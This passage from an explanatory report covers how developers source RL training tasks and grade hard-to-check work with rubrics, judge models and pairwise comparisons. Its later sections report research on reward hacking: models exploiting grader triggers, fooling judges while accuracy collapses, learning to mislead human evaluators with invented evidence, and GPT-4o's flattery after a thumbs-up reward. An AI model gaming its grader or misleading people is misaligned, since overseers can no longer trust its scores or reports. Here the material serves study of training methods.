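64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480

and five runs with the same task cost $2,400. Barber and Denain cite this as what developers spend now, but it was a forecast for about a year ahead. Attempts in August 2025 averaged around 100,000 tokens, which gives about $480 for all five runs.

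The customer price may also overstate the developer's cost. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, $2,400 of tokens would cost the developer about $360 to produce. For a developer short of computing power, $2,400 is still the right figure, because it could have sold the same capacity to customers.

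Erdil and colleagues concluded that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, since it makes little sense to spend heavily on computing to train on poor tasks. Prices hadn't reached that level when Barber and Denain asked about them some months later.

Under the same assumptions, it would be too expensive for developers to have professionals grade every attempt. Five runs of 64 attempts each make 320 in total. If a lawyer needs two hours to grade a legal memo and earns $100 an hour, grading all of them costs $64,000, nearly 27 times the cost of the computing. It is far cheaper to pay the lawyer once to write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a model apply it to every attempt.

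### Signs that developers start with what they can check

Training tasks for language models began with mathematics and code, because a program can verify the answers. One interviewee thought mathematics might now be shrinking as a share of the trade in these tasks. Coding is still growing, and the fastest new growth is in office work such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and thought office workflows fit that description perfectly. A program can check the total on an expense report, for example.

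This is one person's view, but the way developers choose tasks supports it. If all of a model's attempts get the same score, there is no difference between them to train on, so several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. When no attempt succeeds, the supplier has to show that the task is possible, for example by having a second expert solve it without seeing the answer. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer may drop the task for a harder one. Developers can apply these rules only if someone can say what counts as success, which favours checkable tasks.

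Automatic methods for producing coding tasks select even more strictly for tasks that can be checked. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. The pipeline kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change, all those tests passed afterwards, and no other test broke. This rule and other filters left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

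Buyers also care about reward hacking, which interviewees consistently named as their top quality concern. For example, a model asked to repair a program may look up the solution online or, if the supplier was careless with the files, read later versions that already contain the repair. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. This is evidence that developers don't readily accept flawed scores. But reward hacking is easiest to notice when someone can show that the task wasn't really done, so the same care may catch much less of it when the task is to write a market plan.

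Some developers are also trying to make more work checkable. Periodic Labs, a startup that trains AI for science, is building a laboratory to use the results of real experiments as reward signals. Progress will probably be slower than with code, since a single biology experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### Lawyers, doctors and photographers

Developers are nevertheless paying for training material in fields where quality is disputed. Snorkel's experts in law and medicine write grading rubrics as well as tasks, according to Reuters, and Mercor is a large producer of rubrics. Kourabi and Patel report that spending on photography, music and design has also picked up, though coding is still in the most demand. Mercor's contractors have even included specialists in internet memes who train xAI's Grok, although humor has no answer key.

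Hiring a professional doesn't prove that the task is hard to evaluate. A lawyer may write a question about which clause sets the notice period, and a financial analyst may ask for a growth rate that a program can check. Contractors can write strict checks as well as rubrics, and the share of each isn't public.

Developers may train on the professionals' work without using RL. A developer can have an expert write an example answer and train its model to imitate it, which doesn't require a grader. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that the use of such examples had been growing. They add that this approach is more practical where good examples are easy to get but reliable graders aren't. A founder said that developers behind the leaders tend to prefer it because RL is difficult to run on a very large scale. Imitation lets a developer improve its model at hard-to-evaluate work without training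 on flawed scores, although the model may not get much better than its examples.

Barber and Denain's list of office workflows includes both filing an expense report and making slides from a brief. Slides are harder to check because two good sets may have little in common. Interviewees also described growing interest in longer tasks, in which a model works through several applications before submitting a result. If METR's studies of code are a guide, simple checks will miss more as these tasks get longer.

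Developers very likely train on some hard-to-evaluate professional work already, mostly where experts can break it into criteria. The evidence for a large effort to train on strategy or open-ended research is much weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI want models that can do research, and developers are asking for environments based on AI research. But many of these environments have a measurable goal. In one public example, a model has to train a small language model as fast as possible.

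### Training on what customers do

Developers can get training tasks from what users ask a model to do, and scores from how users respond, for example whether they keep the model's work or throw it away. Kourabi and Patel say selected user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, two companies that make AI programming tools, to train competitive models without the resources of a leading developer. Barber and Denain also mention Cursor as a company that can build training tasks from user data.

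Google has an advantage here because hundreds of millions of people use its documents, spreadsheets and email. As of January 2026, Kourabi and Patel expected Google to eventually train its Gemini models on how people use these products, but thought internal politics would slow it down.

Businesses can also train models on their own work. OpenAI sells a service for this, though Kourabi and Patel believed it was unstable and too expensive for most customers. Foody expects companies to start from openly available models and improve them with tests built from their own workflows. Mercor's forecasts depend on such customers. According to 茄子, it expects AI startups and large companies to bring it more revenue than model developers by 2028.

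Scores from real use are least reliable where customers can't judge the work. For example, training on customers' reactions would reinforce a persuasive but wrong tax opinion.

### What outsiders can't see

No developer in these accounts discloses what share of its training goes to hard-to-evaluate tasks. Anthropic's prospectus is unusually detailed about the company's finances, but it treats computing as "a single, shared resource" and doesn't even explain how the company divides it between training, research and customers, as Tom's Hardware notes.

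The suppliers don't know either. One founder told Barber and Denain it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used the company's environments for RL and how much they used them to produce examples for imitation. Exclusive contracts also keep tasks and graders secret. Outsiders may see even less in future, because developers are building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is hiring its own team to build them.

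Even a published share of training devoted to hard-to-evaluate tasks could mislead, depending on what it measured. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains on 10,000 coding tasks that cost $20 each, because software generates them, and 1,000 legal memos that cost $2,000 each. An attempt takes 500,000 tokens for a coding task and 100,000 for a memo, and every task gets the same number of attempts. The memos then make up 9% of the tasks, 91% of the spending on tasks and 2% of the computing used for attempts.

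## How is work without an answer key graded in training?

Paying a lawyer to grade every attempt at a legal memo would cost many times more than the computing, so developers pay for a small amount of human judgement and use it to grade many attempts. They can train a model to predict what people would prefer, have a model apply an expert's criteria or compare attempts with one another, or wait and grade the work by customers' responses and later events.

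### Ratings by people

In RL from human feedback, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of attempts without a person.

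The cost depends on how long people take to choose between two answers. At $100 an hour, 20,000 choices between chat answers would cost about $167,000 if each took five minutes. The same number of choices between legal memos would cost $8 million if each took four hours. Developers can need far more than 20,000 choices. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a widely used reward model trained on 26 million pairs.

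Errors arise because people reward only what they notice, and because the reward model may learn surface features that correlate with their choices, such as length or formatting. In *QUBRIC*, Amazon researchers Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a public reward model, and its answers soon grew longer than the tests allowed. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 71.0 to 25.8. With a length penalty, it scored 71.4, hardly better than before training.

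### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. An expert, or a model that has an expert's answer to work from, writes the criteria for a task and gives each one a weight. Another model, the judge, then decides which criteria each attempt meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the score as

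r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a legal memo earns 4 for the right conclusion, 3 for citing the clause that decides the matter, 2 for warning about the notice period and 1 for clear writing. A memo that forgets the notice period scores (4 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. An ordinary answer key is the special case of a single criterion.

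A bad list of criteria produces bad scores even if the judge applies it perfectly. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions concerns a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The weights they chose for the seven criteria in training add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends all 780 units would probably get 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for using the patient's data, for a score of 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. An answer that gives the safe dose with no explanation would probably get 1.0 for the dose and 0.9 for avoiding the dangerous one, for a score of 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. The answer that could harm the patient therefore scores almost as high as the safe one.

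### How scores become training

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares a group of attempts at the same task and gives each an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose four memos score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.21, so their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first memo's choices more likely and the last memo's less likely. The middle two have no direct effect.

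If all four memos score 0.8, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all four score 0. Pass-or-fail grades often produce such uniform groups. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is uniform with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model succeeds at a hard task 10% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all get the same score is 43%. Partial credit from a rubric makes such uniform groups rarer. But because the method divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. When attempts are about equally good, the judge's random errors can therefore change the model as much as a real difference would. Some versions of the method omit this division.

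*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of partial credit at the investment company Vanguard. The model rewrites a question so that a search engine finds the right document. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria for a judge model.

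Before training, pass-or-fail grades differed between attempts in only 6.5% of groups, compared with about 44% for a blend of the rubric and an automatic search score. After training on the blend, the search engine placed a right document in its top three results for 74.0% of questions. After training on pass-or-fail grades, it did so for 68.0%, worse than the 71.9% for the original questions without rewriting. The search score alone differed between attempts in 41.4% of groups, but training on it did no better than using the original questions. A model needs scores that differ between attempts to learn, but those differences must also reflect quality. The questions had known answers, which makes the result trustworthy but leaves open how well the method works where nobody knows the answer.

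### What rubrics add to an expert's answer

Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, had AI models turn the reference answers to about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions into rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria each. They then used these rubrics to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 attempts per question. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best rubric method gave a relative improvement of up to 31% over training on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. On a multiple-choice science test, the relative improvement was 7%.

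A smaller experiment with 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations separates the ingredients.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

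The best method beat the plain mark by 12 points, and nearly 8 of those came from showing the judge a reference answer. Model-written rubrics were as good as human-written ones when the model had a reference answer. This makes rubrics cheap for questions an expert can answer in advance, but doesn't help much with questions no expert can answer.

The best version had the judge read the whole list and give one mark instead of using the weighted sum. GPT-4o mini graded both the training attempts and the HealthBench results, so part of the health gain may come from learning what GPT-4o mini scores highly. The science test avoids this problem because it has an answer key.

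### Vague questions

The quality of a rubric also depends on the question. Good answers to "explain machine learning" may have little in common, so any criteria are likely to be vague or arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues tried making the questions more specific before writing rubrics for them.

One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model working without guidance narrowed the question to the upper limit in a named 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria in the resulting rubric, so their identical scores were useless for training. The researchers then extracted key points from several strong models' answers and built a case around them, in which a sports doctor sees a powerlifter with an unusually high testosterone reading. On 10 of the 13 criteria in the new rubric, some of the four sampled answers passed and others failed.

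Training with rubrics on the original questions lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 71.0 to 68.6, while training on the rewritten ones raised it to 76.5. The average on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, which the training hadn't covered, rose from 56.4 to 62.7, though each of these results comes from a single run. On the legal test, scores rose 10.7 points on requests for advice and 3.2 on case analysis that needed more legal knowledge. After rewriting, however, the model practises on a narrower, easier-to-grade question instead of the one the customer asked, and the developer has to hope that the skill carries over.

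The wording of a criterion also matters. "Explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding" gives the judge the fact it needs, while a judge using "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation" has to supply that fact itself. Zhang and colleagues found that judge models agreed with one another more often on criteria that stated the fact, though they had only 59 examples of criteria that didn't.

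They also compared five judge models with people on 100 decisions, each about a single criterion. The models agreed with the people 75% to 86% of the time, but their mistakes were systematic, so a developer's choice of judge affects whether grading is too lenient or too strict. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave undeserved credit 25 times and never withheld deserved credit. Claude Sonnet 4 gave undeserved credit once and withheld deserved credit 13 times.

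### Letting a program check what it can

Many answers mix points that a program can check with points that need judgement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, split the grading this way for questions about images, charts and documents. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a number in a chart, a model copies the value from the attempt and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge model grades the remaining criteria. The copying model isn't shown the correct value, because it might then report that value even when the attempt never gave it.

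They also sort the criteria into essential and additional ones. An attempt that clearly fails an essential criterion scores zero, whatever it scores on the rest. Under this rule, the medical answer that recommends 780 units and the one that gives the safe dose without explanation would both score zero, because that rubric also counts the calculation as essential.

Yu and colleagues trained a model on three sets of questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Its average score was 73.5 before training, 76.4 to 77.4 after ordinary training on final answers, and 77.7 to 78.2 after training with criterion-by-criterion checking. The gain over ordinary training was 0.8 to 1.7 points. For both methods, they reported scores from the training stage that did best on those same benchmarks, which inflates both methods' scores.

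They also gave their grader 1,000 deliberately bad attempts. It gave undeserved credit on 11.5% of criteria for attempts that had no final answer, and on 18.0% for attempts designed to fool it. Without the program, these rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2%. A model that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find some ways to reward hack even a careful grader.

### Comparing attempts with one another

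It is often easier to say which of two stories is better than to give each a mark. Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, use this in a method that writes a new rubric for every pair of attempts. The judge lists the differences between the two, turns them into weighted criteria, and gives each criterion a verdict v from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The result is

s = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of +2, −1 and 0, the first attempt wins by 4/6, or about 0.67. The order of the attempts can affect a judge's verdict, so in tests of the judge the team ran every comparison in both orders and counted a preference only when the two verdicts agreed.

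Comparing every pair in a group gets expensive as the group grows. Suppose a model makes 320 attempts at a legal memo, in groups of eight, and each judgement uses 10,000 tokens at $15 per million. Scoring each attempt once would cost $48, while comparing every pair within each group would take 1,120 judgements and cost $168. In practice the comparisons would cost somewhat more, because the judge reads two memos each time.

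| Way of grading | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once | 320 | $48 |
| Eight criteria, one at a time | 2,560 | $384 |
| Every pair, one overall verdict | 1,120 | $168 |
| Every pair, on each of eight criteria | 8,960 | $1,344 |
| Each attempt against one of the group | 280 | $42 |

Jia and colleagues use the cheapest of these in training, with one attempt from each group as the reference for judging the others. All five cost far less than having a lawyer grade every attempt, which would come to $64,000.

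The model they trained averaged 71.3 on five public tests, compared with 69.4 when the judge scored attempts individually and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. More than two-thirds of the gain over the reward model came from one test of how well a model judges writing. The model scored only 0.7 points higher than the one trained with the reward model on IFEval, an instruction-following test scored by a program, and a point lower on a test of emotional intelligence.

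In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the model in its original state, rather than a stronger judge, to compare the model's attempts, mainly at short stories. The method relies on the idea, shared by Leike, that evaluation is easier than generation. They first tested this idea by having a model choose the best of several of its own stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a random one more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model.

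The researchers add a new criterion every 100 training steps and give it half the total weight, while the earlier criteria share the other half. When they trained on a single criterion for longer, the stories kept improving on that criterion but got worse overall. Three professional annotators each compared 500 stories by the trained four-billion-parameter model with stories by the original, and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. But the trained model won only 40% of comparisons with a model twice its size that had not had this training.

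The method also raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Part of that gain may come from training on criteria similar to the test's, since the team derived its 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics. Comparing answers mattered much less for health than for stories. When the judge marked each answer separately instead, the health gain shrank only to 13.4%, while the stories' win rate on one benchmark fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, can be marked one answer at a time, whereas "a clear plot" is easier to recognise by comparison.

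### Who judged the results

A model can improve at pleasing its judge without improving at the task, so a gain means more if someone else measures it.

| Result | Grader in training | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, health | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Gunjal and colleagues, science | GPT-4o mini | Answer key |
| Zhang and colleagues, legal and moral reasoning | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
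| Zhang and colleagues, narrative reasoning | Qwen3-235B | Answer key |
| Yu and colleagues, images | Trained grader model and programs | Programs, and GPT-4o mini for open questions |
| Motwani and colleagues, stories | Frozen copy of the model itself | Three other models, and three people |
| Bansal and colleagues, search | Judge model and search score | Known answers, and two other models |

Only the first result comes from a model that judged its own grading. An outside model is a better check, but models from different companies may share a bias toward, say, confident prose. People judged the trained model's work only in the story experiment.

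The trained models in the table are also small by 2026 standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and several learned from a stronger judge. A developer training the best model in the world has no stronger model to grade it. The story experiment is closest to that situation, since its judge was no better than the model it trained.

### Critics, customers and later events

A critic is a model that points out flaws to a human grader. It might report that a legal memo gives a contract's notice period as 30 days when clause 14 requires 90. The lawyer grading the memo then only has to read clause 14 to check this. If this cut the time per memo from two hours to 30 minutes, the same budget would pay for four times as many grades. The grade would still not reflect flaws that neither the critic nor the lawyer found, and a confident but mistaken critique could mislead the lawyer. In Zhang and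 colleagues' study, the people who checked the judge models saw the models' verdicts and reasons first, which the researchers warn may have influenced them.

Customers' reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and careless reactions matter less when there are many to average. A developer needs about 4,800 reactions to each of two kinds of answer to tell that customers keep 62% of one and 60% of the other. But collecting more reactions doesn't correct for a flaw that customers can't see.

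Grading by the real outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but outcomes take time to arrive and are partly luck. Suppose good business strategies succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 40%. It would take about 48 outcomes of each kind for the difference in success rates to be twice its standard error. GRPO also gives one advantage to the whole attempt, so if a six-month project succeeds, training reinforces its mistakes along with its good decisions.

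### Which work these methods reach

Rubrics and comparisons work best when a judge can read the whole answer and experts can describe in advance what makes an answer good, or at least recognise the better of two. That covers much of what people ask a doctor or lawyer in a single conversation, as well as short pieces of writing. Developers can probably train on this work using flawed but useful scores, and the judging costs tens to hundreds of dollars per task.

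None of these experiments trained a model on work lasting days. Gunjal and colleagues list tasks that require tools as untested. Motwani and colleagues leave research and multi-step planning to future work, because a single score at the end would have to sum up many decisions. They propose grading such work in stages, such as the sources a model collects, then its synthesis, then the report. Each grade would then cover fewer decisions, but someone would still have to know what a good intermediate result looks like.

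For a business strategy or a research direction, often no expert can write the kind of reference answer that mattered most in the health experiment. A judge can compare two proposals, but it can only pick the one that looks more promising today.

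## What does a model learn from a weak reward signal?

A judge that picks whichever proposal looks more promising today will sometimes pick the worse one. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. If the mistakes consistently favour some feature that a model can produce, training moves the model towards that feature instead of towards better proposals.

### Mistakes with and without a pattern

Suppose a grader passes or fails legal memos. It wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones and wrongly fails 20% of the good ones, and its mistakes depend on nothing else in the memo. Good memos then pass 80% of the time and bad ones 10%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes flawed graders by these two error rates, which combine into one number:

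J = 1 − (share of bad work passed) − (share of good work failed)

Here J is 0.7, the difference between the two pass rates. Training compares each attempt with the average of its group, so this difference determines how strongly it favours good work. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a model should learn more slowly as J falls from 1 towards 0, learn nothing when J is 0, and get worse when J is negative, because bad work then scores higher than good work.

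Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much random grading error a model can tolerate in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on 374 short Python problems, using tests to grade its programs. For a random share of the groups of attempts, they reversed every test result, so broken programs scored higher than working ones. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems with correct grading.

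The model scored 0.49 out of 1 before training and 0.89 after training with correct results. When the scores of 20% of the groups were reversed, it still came within 0.01 of 0.89, and at 30% it fell about 0.02 short. At 40% and above, its score dropped substantially. Reversing a group's scores reverses its effect on the model. If this happens to 30% of groups, they cancel the effect of another 30%, which on average leaves 40% of the full effect, in the right direction. The team had only a few runs for each setting, and the results for 20% are also compatible with a loss of nearly 0.03.

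Random error can still harm training. Plesner and colleagues found a loss of three to five points when they reversed 10% of individual attempts or test results instead of whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report one case where a different model collapsed once 30% of the questions had reversed scores. And since developers have limited computing power, a model that learns more slowly may end up worse.

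Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random errors at the same rate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who used a grader that wrongly rewarded arithmetic answers containing a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of the problems on the first try, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct grader. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", success levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it didn't bring enough reward.

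The last result follows from how training compares attempts. If honest attempts at a task pass 80% of the time, a trick that always works earns more reward on average, but one that works half the time earns less. If honest attempts pass only 20% of the time, the trick that works half the time also earns more. Training on difficult tasks can therefore teach a model even an unreliable trick, provided the model stumbles on it often enough for training to reinforce it.

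Training can quickly reinforce a trick that a model has already found. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training a model on only 320 attempts with a grader that it could fool. The share of answers that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model was already fooling the grader often before this training, so the result doesn't show how easily a model finds a trick.

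Some of these failures are crude enough for a developer to spot immediately. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge model tended to approve any answer that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's answers were just the words "Thought Process:". A gradual shift from good reasoning to good presentation would be much harder to notice.

### Workers paid for part of the job

Economists have studied that kind of shift in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, a factory that pays workers per item may get more items of lower quality. When a job has several parts, incentive pay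 makes people work harder and also affects how they divide their effort among the parts.

Their most surprising result is that the best contract may contain no incentives. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how carefully the contractor does it. Work done without care is worthless. In the model, the contractor finds an hour of effort equally burdensome whether it goes into punctuality or care, so any bonus for punctuality will make them put all their effort into it. The homeowner is therefore better off paying a fixed price, even if delays are easy to measure exactly.

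A fixed wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. RL has no equivalent, because training changes nothing if every attempt gets the same score. The closest a developer can come to a fixed wage is to leave a task out of RL and have the model imitate good examples instead.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. A developer can use RL for checkable tasks and imitation for other work, but a single model usually does both kinds of work, and habits learned on one may spread to the other.

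In their analysis, rewarding the measurable part of a job is more attractive when effort on it makes the other part easier. If practice in basic skills makes harder ones easier to teach, test-based pay does less harm. Clear writing may help in a similar way with a market plan, because a muddled argument is easier to spot when it is written clearly.

### Ten units of effort

A small example in the spirit of their analysis shows how a flawed score redirects a model. Suppose a model has 10 units of effort for each report and divides them between substance, x, and appearance, y. The reward is

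√x + k√y

The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The number k is how strongly the grader's score responds to appearance compared with substance. The score is highest when one more unit would add the same amount in either place:

1/(2√x) = k/(2√y), which gives y/x = k²

If the real quality of the report is √x, the results are as follows.

| k | Substance | Appearance | Score | Real quality |
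|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 3.54 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 7.07 | 1.41 |

The score more than doubles from the first row to the last, while the quality falls by more than half. Adding a random number to each score would make the best split harder to find, but wouldn't change which split is best.

k is near zero when a grader checks every figure in a report, and it grows as graders check less. It can also grow when the grader stays the same and the model gets better. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. They also describe a model whose answers scored much higher after training. When researchers rephrased the answers, 43% of the gain disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from wording.

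Training also makes models more capable overall, which can hide the damage or outweigh it. For example, a model might have 6 units of effort before training and put 5 of them into substance. Training raises the total to 10. With k at 0.5, the model puts 8 units into substance, so its reports improve. With k at 1, it puts in 5, the same as before, and all the extra effort goes into appearance. With k at 2, it puts in 2 and the reports get worse, but the developer sees a higher score in all three cases.

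In practice, training gradually moves the model towards the best division of effort, without the model planning it. A developer can stop before the model has moved very far.

### Why aiming at the score can pay

Suppose a grader judges 90 of every 100 tasks correctly and prefers a wrong answer on the other 10. A model that always produces the intended result scores 90, while one that always produces what the grader prefers scores 100. The first model can't close this gap by getting better at the intended work, because it already does that work perfectly. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so with enough practice it favours the second model.

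Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that pursuing a high score is a simple goal that fits every task, so training could reinforce it more often than a habit that helps with only a few. But it calls this outcome far from certain, because a jumble of separate habits that happen to earn high scores would fit the training equally well. Developers can also tell the model in its training instructions that exploiting the grader is acceptable for the exercise, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that follows instructions then scores about as well as one that pursues the score, so training is less likely to favour the score-seeking model.

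### A weak judge and a strong one

With rubrics, a developer can test the effect of a weaker judge directly by changing only the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one in each field.

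They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models from different companies. The weak judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, they also measured how many of the criteria newly credited to the model were rejected by all three panel members.

| Field | Wrong new credits, weak judge | Wrong new credits, strong judge |
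|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the scores kept rising long after the panel saw no further improvement. Results on HealthBench were similar. The model trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge improved until the end. So the model did learn something useful from the weak signal at first. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern of wrong credits when trained with the weak medical judge.

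These results increase the doubt about the health gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported for rubrics, because GPT-4o mini was their judge too.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something only related to what the criterion required. For example, if a criterion required a memo to name a clause and explain its effect, a judge might pass a memo that only named the clause.

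A better judge also doesn't help with flaws that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training with the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers improved by about 1.1 points for completeness but got worse by 0.9 points for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

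The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the answers grew much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. In terms of the effort example, a rubric can leave k high even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

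The strong judge still helped. Overall quality fell less than half as much as with the weak judge in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science. However, Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once for each setting, and the explanation about the rubrics' contents rests on correlations. The panel also consists of models, which may all mark down long answers when a patient or doctor wouldn't. The team checked the panel against medical and science experts on individual criteria, which are easier to judge than which answer is better overall.

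### When people are the graders

The idea that people can be misled in the same way is older than rubric training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested it with small models that are now well out of date. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The questions and programming problems had known solutions, so the researchers could check people's judgments against the correct answers.

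The researchers trained the first model on predictions of human preferences. For programs, they first watched students check code and found that the students wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. After training, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether the model had produced the work before or after training.

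Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and the share of programs they approved by 14.3 points. The share that were correct barely changed. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with one of the reward models, people accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. The equivalent acceptance rate for incorrect programs rose by 18.3 points. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent evidence to support its answers. Its programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

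Graders with more time would have caught more errors, but the added cost would have led many developers to grade fewer attempts. Wen and colleagues could measure the problem only because they had the right answers, which a developer training a model on market plans doesn't have.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes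 together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began to withdraw it fully the following Monday.

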